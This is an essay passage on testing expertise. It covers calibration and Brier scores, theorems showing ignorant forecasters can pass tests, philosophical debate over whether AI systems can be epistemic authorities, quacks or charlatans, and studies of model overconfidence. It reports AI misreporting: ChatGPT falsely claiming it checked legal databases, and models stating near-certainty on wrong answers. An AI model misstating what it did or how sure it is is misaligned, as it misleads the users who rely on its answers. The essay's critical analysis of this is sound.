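The most familiar way to do this is to check calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. A well-calibrated weather forecaster is one for whom it rains on about 30% of the days when she says 30%, on about 80% of the days when she says 80%, and so on. (Researchers use the same measure for language models.)

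Some public experts are very badly calibrated. In *Calibration*, a review of the field, Foster and Vohra (2011) quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's findings on ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% probability, but only 15% came true, while pessimists gave bleak scenarios 70%, and 12% came true.

Good calibration, however, doesn't show that a forecaster knows much. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. Ada looks this up and says 30% every day. Ben studies the clouds, and says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest. Over 40 typical days, their records might look like this:

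| Forecaster | Forecast | Days | Days with rain | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% | 40 | 12 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% | 10 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Ben | 10% | 30 | 3 | 0.09 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help you decide when to take an umbrella. The last column shows this difference using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a wet day as 1 and a dry day as 0. Lower is better. Ada's score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and Ben's is 0.09.

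Foster and Hart explain in *Calibeating* that the Brier score is the sum of two parts. The calibration score measures how far the forecasts are from the actual frequencies of rain, and the refinement score measures how well the forecaster has sorted the days into wetter and drier groups. Ada and Ben both have a calibration score of zero, so their Brier scores differ only in refinement, which Foster and Hart take as evidence of expertise. They also show how to improve the calibration of any series of forecasts without losing this expertise. For example, a forecaster who said 10% before every wet day and 90% before every dry one would be badly calibrated, but his forecasts would be very useful to anyone who noticed the pattern.

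The Brier score also depends on how hard the weather is to predict. In a desert where it rains on 1% of days, someone who always says 1% will score about 0.01, far better than Ben, without knowing any meteorology. A tester can use the score to compare people who forecast the same events, but must already know something about the weather to say what score proves expertise.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

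Ada had to know how often it rains, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing even that. The forecaster only needs to remember past forecasts and past weather, and to choose some of her forecasts at random. Whatever the weather does, their method brings the calibration score arbitrarily close to zero, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, if the test goes on for long enough.

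The randomness is essential. Without it, an enemy who controlled the weather and knew the forecaster's method could work out each forecast in advance, then make it dry whenever she said 50% or more and wet whenever she said less. Every forecast would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points, and her calibration score would never fall below 0.25. If she picks the forecast at random, he has to choose the weather without knowing what she will say.

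She can use this roughly as follows. Suppose it has rained on 45% of the days when she said 40%, and also on 45% of the days when she said 50%. She tosses a coin to decide which to say today. Rain improves her record if she said 50% and worsens it if she said 40%, and a dry day does the reverse. Since the weather can't depend on the coin, the gains and losses roughly cancel over time, and what remains becomes negligible if her forecasts are finely spaced.

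Foster and Vohra's review also gives a more general proof. If the enemy had to announce his plan first, including any dice he would roll, the forecaster could work out the true probability of rain each day and report it, which would make her calibrated. Since she can do this well against every plan he might announce, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that she also has a random strategy that does as well without any announcement.

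Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, noticed that this argument applies to many tests besides calibration. It works for any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and gives a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least, say, a 95% chance of passing. If the enemy announced his plan, even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather could report the true probabilities and pass with at least that chance. By the same reasoning, she has a random strategy that passes at least 95% of the time however the weather turns out.

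Sandroni's theorem covers much more demanding tests than calibration, such as separately checking the forecasts for days that follow two wet days. It doesn't cover a test that passes only people with a Brier score below 0.1, because that test can fail someone who knows everything there is to know. If rain were as unpredictable as a coin toss, for example, someone who knew this would say 50% every day, score 0.25 and fail.

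Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because Shmaya proved a similar result for an extremely broad class of tests that may use an infinite record. It helps to drop the demand that the test pass the truth whatever it is. Stewart showed that effective tests are generally possible if the tester starts with some beliefs about how the world works and accepts a small risk, as judged by those beliefs, of failing a real expert. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, consider only theories that people can learn from data. Their test asks the expert to name a date by which he will know enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies, and an ignorant expert can't cheat on it.

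Cheating may also take too much computation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test, described in Foster and Vohra's review, that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers. Nobody knows a fast general way to do this on ordinary computers.

### Comparing two forecasters

*On comparison of expert* (2017) notes that people can often choose among several forecasters, as in weather, finance and medical prognosis. Comparing forecasters makes a pretender's task much harder. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) proved that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, to any degree of precision, within a fixed time, even if the tester has no prior knowledge of the probabilities.

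The client can keep a running score of which forecaster gave more probability to what happened, starting with even odds on Ada and Ben. If Ben says 90%, Ada says 30% and it rains, the client multiplies the odds in Ben's favour by 0.9 ÷ 0.3, which is 3. If it stays dry, the client multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.7, which is a seventh. After the 40 days in the table, the odds would be about 92,000 to 1 for Ben. If Ada's forecasts had been almost the same as Ben's, the odds would have moved very slowly, but then it would hardly matter whom the client listened to.

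Ada can't get round this test as she could the others, because it compares her with someone who knows more. Suppose that every night a hidden coin toss decides whether the chance of rain the next day will be 90% or 10%. If Ada says 50% every day, no tester who sees only her forecasts and the weather can fault her, because 50% is the correct probability for anyone who hasn't seen the coin. Ben, who has seen it, says 90% or 10% and beats her. Al-Najjar and Weinstein trace the earlier impossibility results to the equivalence, when there is only one expert, between a lottery over possible probabilities and a single overall probability. The two are no longer equivalent when someone else knows how the lottery came out.

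Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, use a test called cross-calibration, which checks whether each expert is still calibrated when the tester sorts the days by the other experts' forecasts. On the days when Ben said 90% and Ada said 30%, it rained 90% of the time, so Ada fails. Ben passes because he is still calibrated when his days are sorted by Ada's forecasts. An expert who knows the true probabilities will pass whatever the others do, and false experts will fail except under a "small" set of true probabilities. "Small" is meant here in a topological sense, which doesn't guarantee that those exceptions are unlikely.

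These results assume that the pretender can't copy. If Ada heard Ben's forecast before giving her own, she could repeat it and look just as good, so a tester should collect forecasts separately. The results also depend mostly on one of the candidates being a real expert. A client who compares two quacks may only find out which is less bad. According to Foster and Vohra's review, Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni proved that when no forecaster knows the truth, each can still produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test meant to pick out one who does.

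### From weather forecasters to doctors

The impossibility theorems show that a strategy for passing exists, but not that actual pretenders use it. A sincere quack has no reason to randomize his forecasts, and Tetlock's confident pundits failed the calibration test that, in theory, an ignorant person can pass. A charlatan who knew the mathematics might try the strategy, but he would need to know how the tester would judge him and to have a long series of similar questions whose answers soon became known.

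The theorems also assume a tester who knows nothing about the subject and is willing to accept any pattern of events as the truth. Medical examiners, by contrast, already know the answers to their questions, so Sandroni's proof gives no reason to think that someone ignorant of medicine could pass a medical exam by choosing answers at random. The results apply most directly when nobody knows the answers in advance and the tester can judge only by the expert's forecasts and the outcomes.

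Most expert advice doesn't produce such a tidy record either. A surgeon may see a patient recover after an operation, but never sees what would have happened without it. Advice can also change the outcome. If a doctor correctly warns that a patient is likely to have a heart attack, and the patient prevents it by taking the right drugs, a tester who only compared forecasts with outcomes would count the warning as wrong.

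A predatory expert could do well even on a perfect test of forecasting. Someone like Nassar could give a tester his honest opinion about how long an ankle would take to heal, then lie to the patient about what the treatment required. Forecasts show whether he meets the competence condition. To check the performance condition, a tester would have to compare what he knows with what he tells his patients in private.

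## Can an AI system be an authority, a quack or a charlatan?

Comparing what an adviser knows with what he tells people makes sense only if he knows something, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model knows anything. Jäger's definitions allow AI systems to count as "sources", though he doesn't settle whether any authority they have derives from people. But he also says that where the client's goal is true belief, an authority must have more true beliefs than the client. A system without beliefs would fail this requirement even if all its answers were right.

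Rico Hauswald addressed this question in a 2025 article on artificial epistemic authorities. Mizrahi recounts the usual argument against counting AI systems as authorities in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025). An authority on a subject knows or understands much more about it than a novice does. Knowledge and understanding require mental states that are about something, such as beliefs. Language models have no such states, so on this argument they can't be authorities.

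Hauswald questions this argument because people use language models much as they use experts. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, imagines a scientist who gives a draft paper to Google's Gemini. He asks it to summarise research in an unfamiliar field, as he might ask an expert, and then to suggest improvements, as he might ask an adviser. He then chats with it about the work as he would with someone in his laboratory. Most users can't follow how a model arrives at an answer, just as most patients can't follow a doctor's reasoning. If two models disagree, a user faces Goldman's problem of the novice and two experts.

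Hauswald sees three ways to resolve this problem. Philosophers could deny that language models are authorities, accept that the models have beliefs, or redefine authority so that it doesn't require beliefs.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour, so a machine could have a belief if something inside it played the right role. Bell mentions recent work that is optimistic about mental states even in present-day systems, but thinks it sensible to presume for now that they have none.

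Hauswald prefers to change the definition. On his account, a user defers to a language model by treating its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to justify believing what they suggest. The outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably connected to the truth, whether or not the model believes anything.

Bell objects that this lets in far too much. A tree's rings are a reliable sign of its age, so on Hauswald's definition they would be an epistemic authority. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on why people defer to AI, similarly holds that people don't usually treat clocks, maps and calculators as authorities in the same sense, because these have no expertise, judgment or responsibility. (The same paper also says that many people regularly grant epistemic authority to a calculator, so ordinary usage may not settle much.)

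Adding a requirement of responsiveness might rescue the definition. Croce, whom Jäger quotes on this point, holds that an authority responds to a person's epistemic needs. A friend in Kuala Lumpur and a webcam there can both tell you whether it is raining, but only the friend can help when you ask whether the ground will be dry enough for a wedding. Chatbots also adapt to what someone is trying to find out, while webcams and tree rings don't, so the requirement would include a reliable chatbot and exclude tree rings without deciding whether the chatbot has beliefs.

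### Accuracy without understanding

In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine reject the idea that people have a duty to rely on an AI system because it is highly accurate. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the abilities and intellectual character of the person who has it, and argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems don't have. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich, they conclude that AI can't be an expert and can hold only a weak kind of authority in certain contexts.

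Even when an adviser's answers are right, understanding matters because it protects clients if circumstances change. Suppose a program has learned to recognise dangerous moles partly from the rulers that dermatologists place beside them in photographs. It does well on hospital pictures and badly on pictures that people take at home. Someone who understood what makes a mole dangerous would not rely on the rulers. Accuracy on familiar cases therefore doesn't prove that a system understands, but testers can change the circumstances on purpose. If the system stays accurate through all of these changes, its clients get most of what they wanted from an adviser who understands.

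Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026) reach a similar conclusion about medical AI with a different argument. They borrow Popowicz's idea that a doctor's authority comes from the scientific method behind medical practice, and argue that medical AI relies on a different method. In their view, as long as medicine looks for causes, medical AI is a tool for doctors and not an authority that could challenge them.

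None of this rules out authority in the sense that matters to a client. A grandmother who explains to her grandson how fish breathe may have a limited understanding of gills, but she is still an authority for him.

Ferrario and colleagues argue that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. This account works well for a dermatologist who knows when to ignore the program, but less well for someone at home with a worrying mole, who can't supply the understanding that the program lacks. That person is also part of the hybrid, and it is hard to see how a hybrid could be an authority for one of its own parts.

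### The bullshit argument

One of Mizrahi's two arguments against treating language models as authorities is that if they are bullshit machines, they don't deserve epistemic respect. The idea that they are comes largely from Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, who argued in 2024 that ChatGPT is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. They object to the common practice of calling a chatbot's false statements hallucinations, because the word implies that the chatbot misperceived the world, and they argue that it wasn't representing the world at all. Developers train a language model to predict the next word, so it produces plausible text whether or not the text is true.

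Hicks and colleagues call speech "soft" bullshit if it shows indifference to the truth, and "hard" bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead people about his aims. They think ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. They are more tentative about the hard kind because it would require ChatGPT to have intentions, though it might get these from the people who designed it to sound as if it cared about the truth.

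*On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) argues that a chatbot has a model of discourse but no model of the world. Telling it to answer truthfully only adds words to the text it is continuing. It also can't be sincere, because sincerity means saying what one believes and a chatbot has no beliefs. Magnus concludes that a chatbot isn't the sort of thing that could be an authority.

He asks readers to imagine a language model trained on everything people write about chess, including gossip. It might play reasonably well for a while, then make an illegal move or produce an anecdote about Bobby Fischer instead of a move.

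One experiment seems to count against Magnus's view. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model of the kind behind ChatGPT on only written records of Othello games. It learned to suggest mostly legal moves, and the researchers found strong evidence that it represented the state of the board internally. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training text also covers the history of the game and Shakespeare's play of the same name, and that any of this might interfere with its choice of moves. He argues that any model of the board a chatbot has is only part of its model of discourse.

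Anyone who gives this reply concedes a lot, because if learning to predict text can produce a working model of a board, then a model of discourse can contain a model of something besides discourse. The remaining questions are how accurate that inner model is and how easily irrelevant text disturbs it. Testers can measure both, and a result for a 2023 chatbot is weak evidence about a current one.

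*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) makes a mathematical case against language models. Given the text so far, *c*, a model assigns a probability P(*w* | *c*) to every word or word fragment *w* in its vocabulary. The program picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe this as a random walk through a network of words. They argue that nothing inside the system separates true continuations from false ones, because both come from the same probabilities. On their view, a larger model is more fluent but no closer to knowledge.

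They also compare human and machine judgment at seven stages, from taking in information to making a final judgment, and find a fundamental difference at each. A person who hears "say that again and see what happens" can hear the threat in the speaker's voice, while a model that receives only the words may treat them as neutral. They say that at a later stage people monitor their own reasoning and notice doubts, while a model has only "forced confidence". They call the result Epistemia, a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation and people feel that they know something without having judged it.

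Quattrociocchi and colleagues correctly describe how a model selects words, but they leave out how it arrives at the probabilities. These depend on the whole text so far, so the model has to compute them afresh at every step. If the text is "17 × 24 =", a model that can multiply will put nearly all the probability on 408, and one that can't will spread it over many numbers. Both are random walks in Quattrociocchi and colleagues' sense, but only the first is useful to someone who needs the answer. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether anything there distinguishes true statements from false ones.

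People who don't use chatbots also feel they know things they haven't judged for themselves. Hardwig believed in relativity this way, but someone at the end of the chain of people he relied on had the evidence. A chatbot's answer may combine thousands of texts in a way that nobody has checked, in which case there may be nobody who has the evidence for it. This seems a better reason to worry about Epistemia than the user's lack of effort.

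Several critics reject the bullshit thesis because it relies on attitudes that a machine may not have. In a talk on the debate, Wyatt discusses David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan's objection that an account of AI bullshit should look at the outputs, and develops an account based on the quality of those outputs. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* describes ChatGPT as a formal system governed by statistical patterns, and reserves the name "bullshit machines" for AI systems that imitate scientific or mathematical rigour without any logical structure. Hauswald replied to Mizrahi in early 2026 in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, which had published Mizrahi's criticism, and asked in his title why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines".

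An adviser can be reliable without caring about the truth. If a railway clerk reads out departure times without caring whether they are right, passengers will still catch their trains as long as the timetable is accurate. Indifference is a bad sign in most people because caring about the truth makes them check. With an AI system, the developers can do the caring, by testing its answers and training it towards the correct ones.

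Mizrahi's argument works only if bullshit is an unreliable guide to the truth. Frankfurt's definition doesn't guarantee this, since he allows that bullshit can be true. An account based on the quality of outputs would come closer to guaranteeing it, but then whether a model is a bullshit machine would depend on how good its answers are on a given subject. The same model could be one for case law but not for spelling.

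Even an unreliable source can be useful to people who can check what it produces, as Landes (2025) argues in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*. If a chatbot suggests ten reasons why a spreadsheet isn't working and nine are wrong, the user can try them all and keep the one that works. Trying each answer would be a dangerous way to find the right dose of a drug. Checking also makes the user rely less on the chatbot's authority, because she then has her own reasons to believe the answer.

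### Who answers for the answer?

Mizrahi's other argument is that language models can't take responsibility for their outputs or be held to account for them. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *The Testimony Gap*. Philosophers have long discussed a "responsibility gap", which opens when a machine causes harm and nobody seems to be responsible. Sparrow and colleagues think the same considerations create a gap in testimony, because a machine can't answer for the worth of its statements. On their view, its "assertions" justify a belief only when one or more people accept responsibility for them.

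This fits the idea that a speaker gives a listener a kind of guarantee. If a doctor tells you that a mole is harmless and your sister asks how you know, you can refer her to the doctor. If a chatbot told you, you can only refer her to more of its output. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes a related problem in research. Scientists in large collaborations have to trust specialists whose work they can't check, and philosophers largely accept that such trust is possible only between agents who can be accountable for what they do. Scientists who rely on an opaque AI application are just as dependent on it, but they have no accountable agent to trust.

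The argument seems too strong as a claim about what justifies belief. When a smoke alarm goes off, the people in the house have excellent reason to believe that something is burning, even if the alarm's maker went bankrupt years ago and nobody is left to answer for it. Sparrow and colleagues could reply that the alarm is evidence and not testimony. If so, a well-tested chatbot's answers could be good evidence too, and people could reasonably believe them without having anyone to complain to.

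Accountability does have a practical benefit. A doctor who could lose her licence has a reason to check a dose twice, and a patient who knows this has a reason to believe her. A model has no licence to lose, but the firm behind it does have something at stake. The firm could provide that accountability by accepting responsibility for the model's answers, though the law may not require it to.

### Instruments, experts and stand-ins

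Much of this dispute is about whether AI systems should be classed as experts or as instruments. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, finds that the AI systems scientists use have characteristics of both. Boisseau, in *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, complains that people unscrupulously present AI systems as able to make decisions and issue diagnoses. In 2026 she criticised the analogy between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy is meant to show only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that a thing might be both an instrument and an expert.

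If so, people could check it the way laboratories check an instrument, by measuring something whose value they already know, or the way clients check an expert, by asking for reasons. Asking for reasons is riskier with a chatbot. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. According to Magnus, one of them had asked whether the cases were real, and ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not consult. Chatbots can now often search databases, but users still need to see the search results, not just a statement that the chatbot searched.

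Bell suggests that philosophers can make progress without first deciding what AI systems are. They can model an AI system as a testifier, reasoning about it as if it were a person giving testimony without claiming that it is one. Bell adapts three conditions for doing this from the philosopher Mary Hesse. The person and the system must have similar observable features, these features must be what settles the question in the human case, and no known difference between the two may stop the features from settling it for the system.

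Bell's main example is Amber Ross's 2024 argument that people can sometimes defer to an AI system they can't understand, since they already defer to experts they can't understand. One condition for deferring to an expert is that laypeople haven't done the reasoning themselves. Applied directly to AI, the condition would be that no person or transparent program has done the system's task. Bell points out that this would excuse people from tasks they could easily do themselves. Ross instead requires that nobody has done the task on the same scale, and Bell thinks one finds such improvements by going back to the human case.

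The method is sensible, and Bell applies it to the choice between two AI systems, expecting the answer to depend on agreement, track records and bias, as it does with human experts. An important difference is that two doctors who agree have usually examined the patient separately, while two chatbots may have learned from much the same text or may even run on the same model. The chatbots' agreement could therefore be as predictable as that of the millions in Barnett's example who all judged chicks in the same way.

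Bell also warns that the method is unsuitable for questions about what an AI system is like inside, and lists beliefs and sincerity among the things that people have and AI systems lack. The distinction between quacks and charlatans depends on both.

### Looking for the pretender

An AI system can be a false authority, because this only requires that its clients be wrong about what it can or will do for them. The same chatbot could be an authority for a user on French grammar but a false authority on her lease.

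Someone who thinks that only a being with beliefs can be an authority would do better to call an accurate AI system a good instrument, and to keep "false authority" for sources that fail their clients. Calling every AI adviser a false authority would put a system that is always right in the same class as Kickl on ivermectin.

A quack or a charlatan must also want people to treat him as an authority. Suppose a company instructs a general-purpose language model to answer as Dr Vera, a dermatologist with 20 years' experience, and advertises the result as an app for people worried about their skin. The app's answers about moles are little better than guesses, but its users believe them. There are at least four ways to say who the false authority is.

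The false authority could be the model. If a model wants nothing, it doesn't want anyone to treat it as an authority, so by Jäger's definitions it is an unintended false authority, like Narayan. That label is correct but misleading, because the model's text constantly encourages users to treat it as an authority, whereas Narayan did nothing to encourage her students. Training may have strengthened this tendency, for example if developers trained the model on ratings from people who preferred confident answers. The model may then be like an orchid that attracts male wasps by looking like a female. The resemblance helped the orchid's ancestors reproduce, but the orchid doesn't want to deceive the wasps.

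The model also creates a problem for the broad definition of a charlatan, on which he only has to lack the belief that he is competent. Anything without beliefs meets that condition, so only the further requirement of wanting to be treated as an authority prevents every incompetent model from being a charlatan. The broad definition works for an influencer who has never thought about whether she knows enough, because she could have thought about it. It should probably apply only to beings that can have a view of their own competence.

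Dr Vera herself is another candidate. In the story she has two decades of experience and believes, correctly, that she is a good dermatologist, so she is neither a quack nor a charlatan. But the users don't know it is a story. Magnus discusses Fintan Mallory's view that people who read a chatbot's output as meaningful assertion are engaging in make-believe. This is harmless if they know they are doing it, as an audience does when an actor plays a doctor.

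Characters that present themselves as AI assistants are different, because their claims about themselves can be true or false of the actual system. ChatGPT's claim to have checked the legal databases, for example, was a false statement about a real program. An assistant that regularly overstated its abilities would sound like a quack. But its self-description may be only part of a scripted role, and the developer could make it modest with new instructions without changing how accurate the system is.

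The company is the easiest candidate to classify, because the people in it have beliefs and desires. If they sincerely think that the app is good at judging moles, the company resembles a quack. If they have seen the test results and advertise it anyway, the company resembles a charlatan. This second resemblance is indirect, because the company claims a dermatologist's skill for its product rather than for itself, much like a clinic that puts an unqualified man in a white coat.

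A company can be as divided as the healer who deceives himself. Its engineers may know that the app fails on dark skin while its marketing department has never asked. If another company developed the underlying model, it may have warned against medical use, and the makers of the app may have ignored the warning. The developer is then in much the same position as Narayan, and the makers of the app are the ones who want people's trust.

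Finally, there may be no one pretending. Someone downloads a free model that nobody has advertised as a medical adviser, asks it about a mole and believes the answer. If the model can't help her, she has a false authority, but there need not be a quack or a charlatan. Similarly, the tradition of bleeding the sick misled people for centuries, although many who passed it on had no wish to be treated as authorities.

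| Candidate | Wants to be treated as an authority? | View of own competence | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Only if training can produce something like wanting | Only if something in it can play the role of a belief | Unintended false authority |
| Dr Vera | In the story | Rightly confident, in the story | A real doctor, but a fictional one |
| The company | Yes, on behalf of its product | Depends on what its staff believe | Quack or charlatan |
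| No one | No | None | False authority without a pretender |

In the case of Dr Vera, the company is the best candidate for the one pretending, while the users are wrong about the app. With human quacks and charlatans, the one pretending is also the one people are wrong about, so Jäger had no reason to separate the two.

### What could stand in for a belief?

The model would be a more serious candidate if something inside it worked like a belief about its own competence. Functionalists would look for a state that depends on how well the system is doing and changes its behaviour accordingly. If researchers found an internal signal that tended to be higher when the model's answers were right, they could lower it artificially and see whether the model became more likely to express doubt, look something up or decline to answer.

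Such a signal would let us tell apart systems that look the same to their users. For example, three apps might each answer 100 questions about moles, get 55 right and tell the user every time that they are certain.

| Average internal signal | What users read | Closest human type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | "Certain" | Quack |
| 0.55 | "Certain" | Charlatan |
| No such signal | "Certain" | Neither |

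The comparison with people is imperfect because confidence in an answer differs from a view of one's own competence. A good doctor may be unsure of many diagnoses and still rightly think that she is well qualified to make them. A system's average confidence across a whole subject comes closer to such a view, but it does not show whether the system is much more competent than its clients.

The gap between signal and text in the app with the average of 0.55 might also exist only because its developers rewarded confident wording. The signal is not evidence that the app wants people to treat it as an authority. Researchers would need other evidence, such as the app leaving out its doubts mainly when a user is about to consult someone else.

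Quattrociocchi and colleagues' phrase "forced confidence" suggests that models have no such signal. Researchers have begun to test this empirical claim by measuring what models can report about their own errors.

If nothing in a model can stand in for belief, then a model can be a false authority but can't be a quack or a charlatan, except figuratively. Only people would be to blame. The usual remedies, informing quacks and penalizing charlatans, would not work on a model unless its developers altered it. Users would also have to stop treating signs of conviction as evidence of sincerity, because a model can produce the same assured sentence whatever is happening inside it.

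If there is such a signal, it also matters for judging the company, because developers can examine a model's internal states in a way that nobody can examine a charlatan's hidden doubts. If a company found that its app's signal was around 0.55 on moles and kept selling Dr Vera's answers as certain, it could no longer claim to be an honest quack.

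## Do AI advisers know where their competence ends?

Asking where an AI adviser's competence ends assumes that it has some, and several AI systems clearly do. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), they turned 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department records into exercises. The system, or a doctor, started with a few facts about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before making a diagnosis. One AI program supplied information from the patient's record, and another compared the final diagnosis with the documented one.

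| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% correct | 36.1% correct |
| Emergency department | 80.3% correct | 46.8% correct |

The doctors who scored 36.1% could consult reference materials. Doctors without them scored 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft's system has a large lead over both, but each doctor worked alone, and a generalist stuck on a case this hard would normally ask a specialist. EconoTimes notes that Microsoft did not test specialist teams, and that simulated cases can't show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

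The lead also belongs to the whole system rather than to the language model inside it. MAI-DxO makes a model simulate a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, request information and check the evidence. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, found that this arrangement raised the accuracy of ordinary models by an average of 11 percentage points. Someone who types symptoms into a chatbot has no such panel and no laboratory to provide test results. MAI-DxO could therefore be an authority for a doctor even if a chatbot running on the same model is a false authority for the doctor's patient.

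AI did worse in a second comparison. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Neither comparison shows whether a system can tell its good answers from its bad ones. MAI-DxO gets about one in six of the journal's cases wrong, and it would be much more useful to a doctor if it could flag the answers that were likely to be wrong.

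### Strong on hard questions, unreliable on easy ones

People who can do a hard task can usually do easier ones in the same field, so we don't ask a heart surgeon to prove she can read a thermometer. Goldman's advice about track records depends on a similar inference, in which a novice checks the answers she can and uses them to judge how far to trust the rest.

This inference is much weaker for language models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra did best at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026),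 in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Small error rates would explain much of that drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, it will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. The best models could also solve a question from every family at least once in four tries, so they didn't lack the ability altogether. A user who gets the right answer to an easy question from a chatbot may still get a wrong one when asking again tomorrow or after changing a detail.

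The exam makes models look worse at easy tasks than they are in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. Seeing what was in a picture was involved in 73% of the wrong answers. That weakness matters for Dr Vera's users, who send photographs of moles.

### Asking a model how sure it is

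A person with uneven abilities can still be a good adviser if he knows their limits. Testers can check a model for this in several ways without deciding whether it has beliefs. Similarly, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that a trustworthy AI system must show that it is competent, be open to being proved wrong and behave in epistemically virtuous ways, whether or not it can form justified beliefs.

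The simplest method is to ask the model for its confidence as a number. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ConfidenceBench* with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. The questions included calculations, puzzles about moving objects, and requests for a particular word in a well-known book. Others were practically impossible to answer, such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on 1 April 2026.

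The test used the Brier score, on which lower is better. Someone who picks one of four answers at random and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had a minute per question and internet access (0.105). But five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Overconfidence can easily make even a fairly accurate model score worse than the random guesser. A model that gets 60% of the questions right but always claims to be certain would score 0.40.

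The errors went in both directions. On the impossible questions, the better models tended to report 25% confidence, although they guessed right more often than that, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on every type of question. We wouldn't expect these results if models had only the "forced confidence" that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe. But ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that a stated probability may partly reflect how a model follows instructions. A model could learn to answer 25% whenever a question has four options and looks unanswerable, without keeping track of what it knows.

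Testers can also estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. If a tester asks whether a mole is dangerous and allows only "yes" or "no", the model might give "yes" a probability of 0.8, which the tester can treat as its confidence in that answer. This works less well for longer answers, because the model splits the probability between wordings that mean the same thing, such as "harmless" and "benign". Outsiders often can't see these probabilities for commercial models.

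*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models have usable internal signals of uncertainty, and that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. So the internal signal that would separate a quack-like app from a charlatan-like one seems to exist, at least for simple questions. But ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite research showing that training on human feedback distorts models' internal probabilities. Such training would make a model more like a charlatan if it changed only the model's wording, but more like a quack if it also raised the model's internal confidence.

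### How overconfident are current models?

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested one model from each of six companies on 41 questions about invented financial and insurance documents. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant files and three times with the whole folder, which included many irrelevant ones. The models also had to state their confidence. The averages below for two of the models are calculated from his breakdown of the answers.

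| Model | Files | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant ones only | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Whole folder | 98% | 79% |
| Fable 5 | Relevant ones only | 92% | 89% |
| Fable 5 | Whole folder | 88% | 81% |

With only the relevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, but 21 were wrong. Its confidence gave users almost no help in deciding which answers to check. It was also too high, whereas Ada's daily forecast of a 30% chance of rain was right on average.

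Fable 5's confidence was more useful. When it had the whole folder, it gave six answers a confidence below 60%, and five of them were wrong. But only 17 of the 26 answers it rated between 80% and 89% were right.

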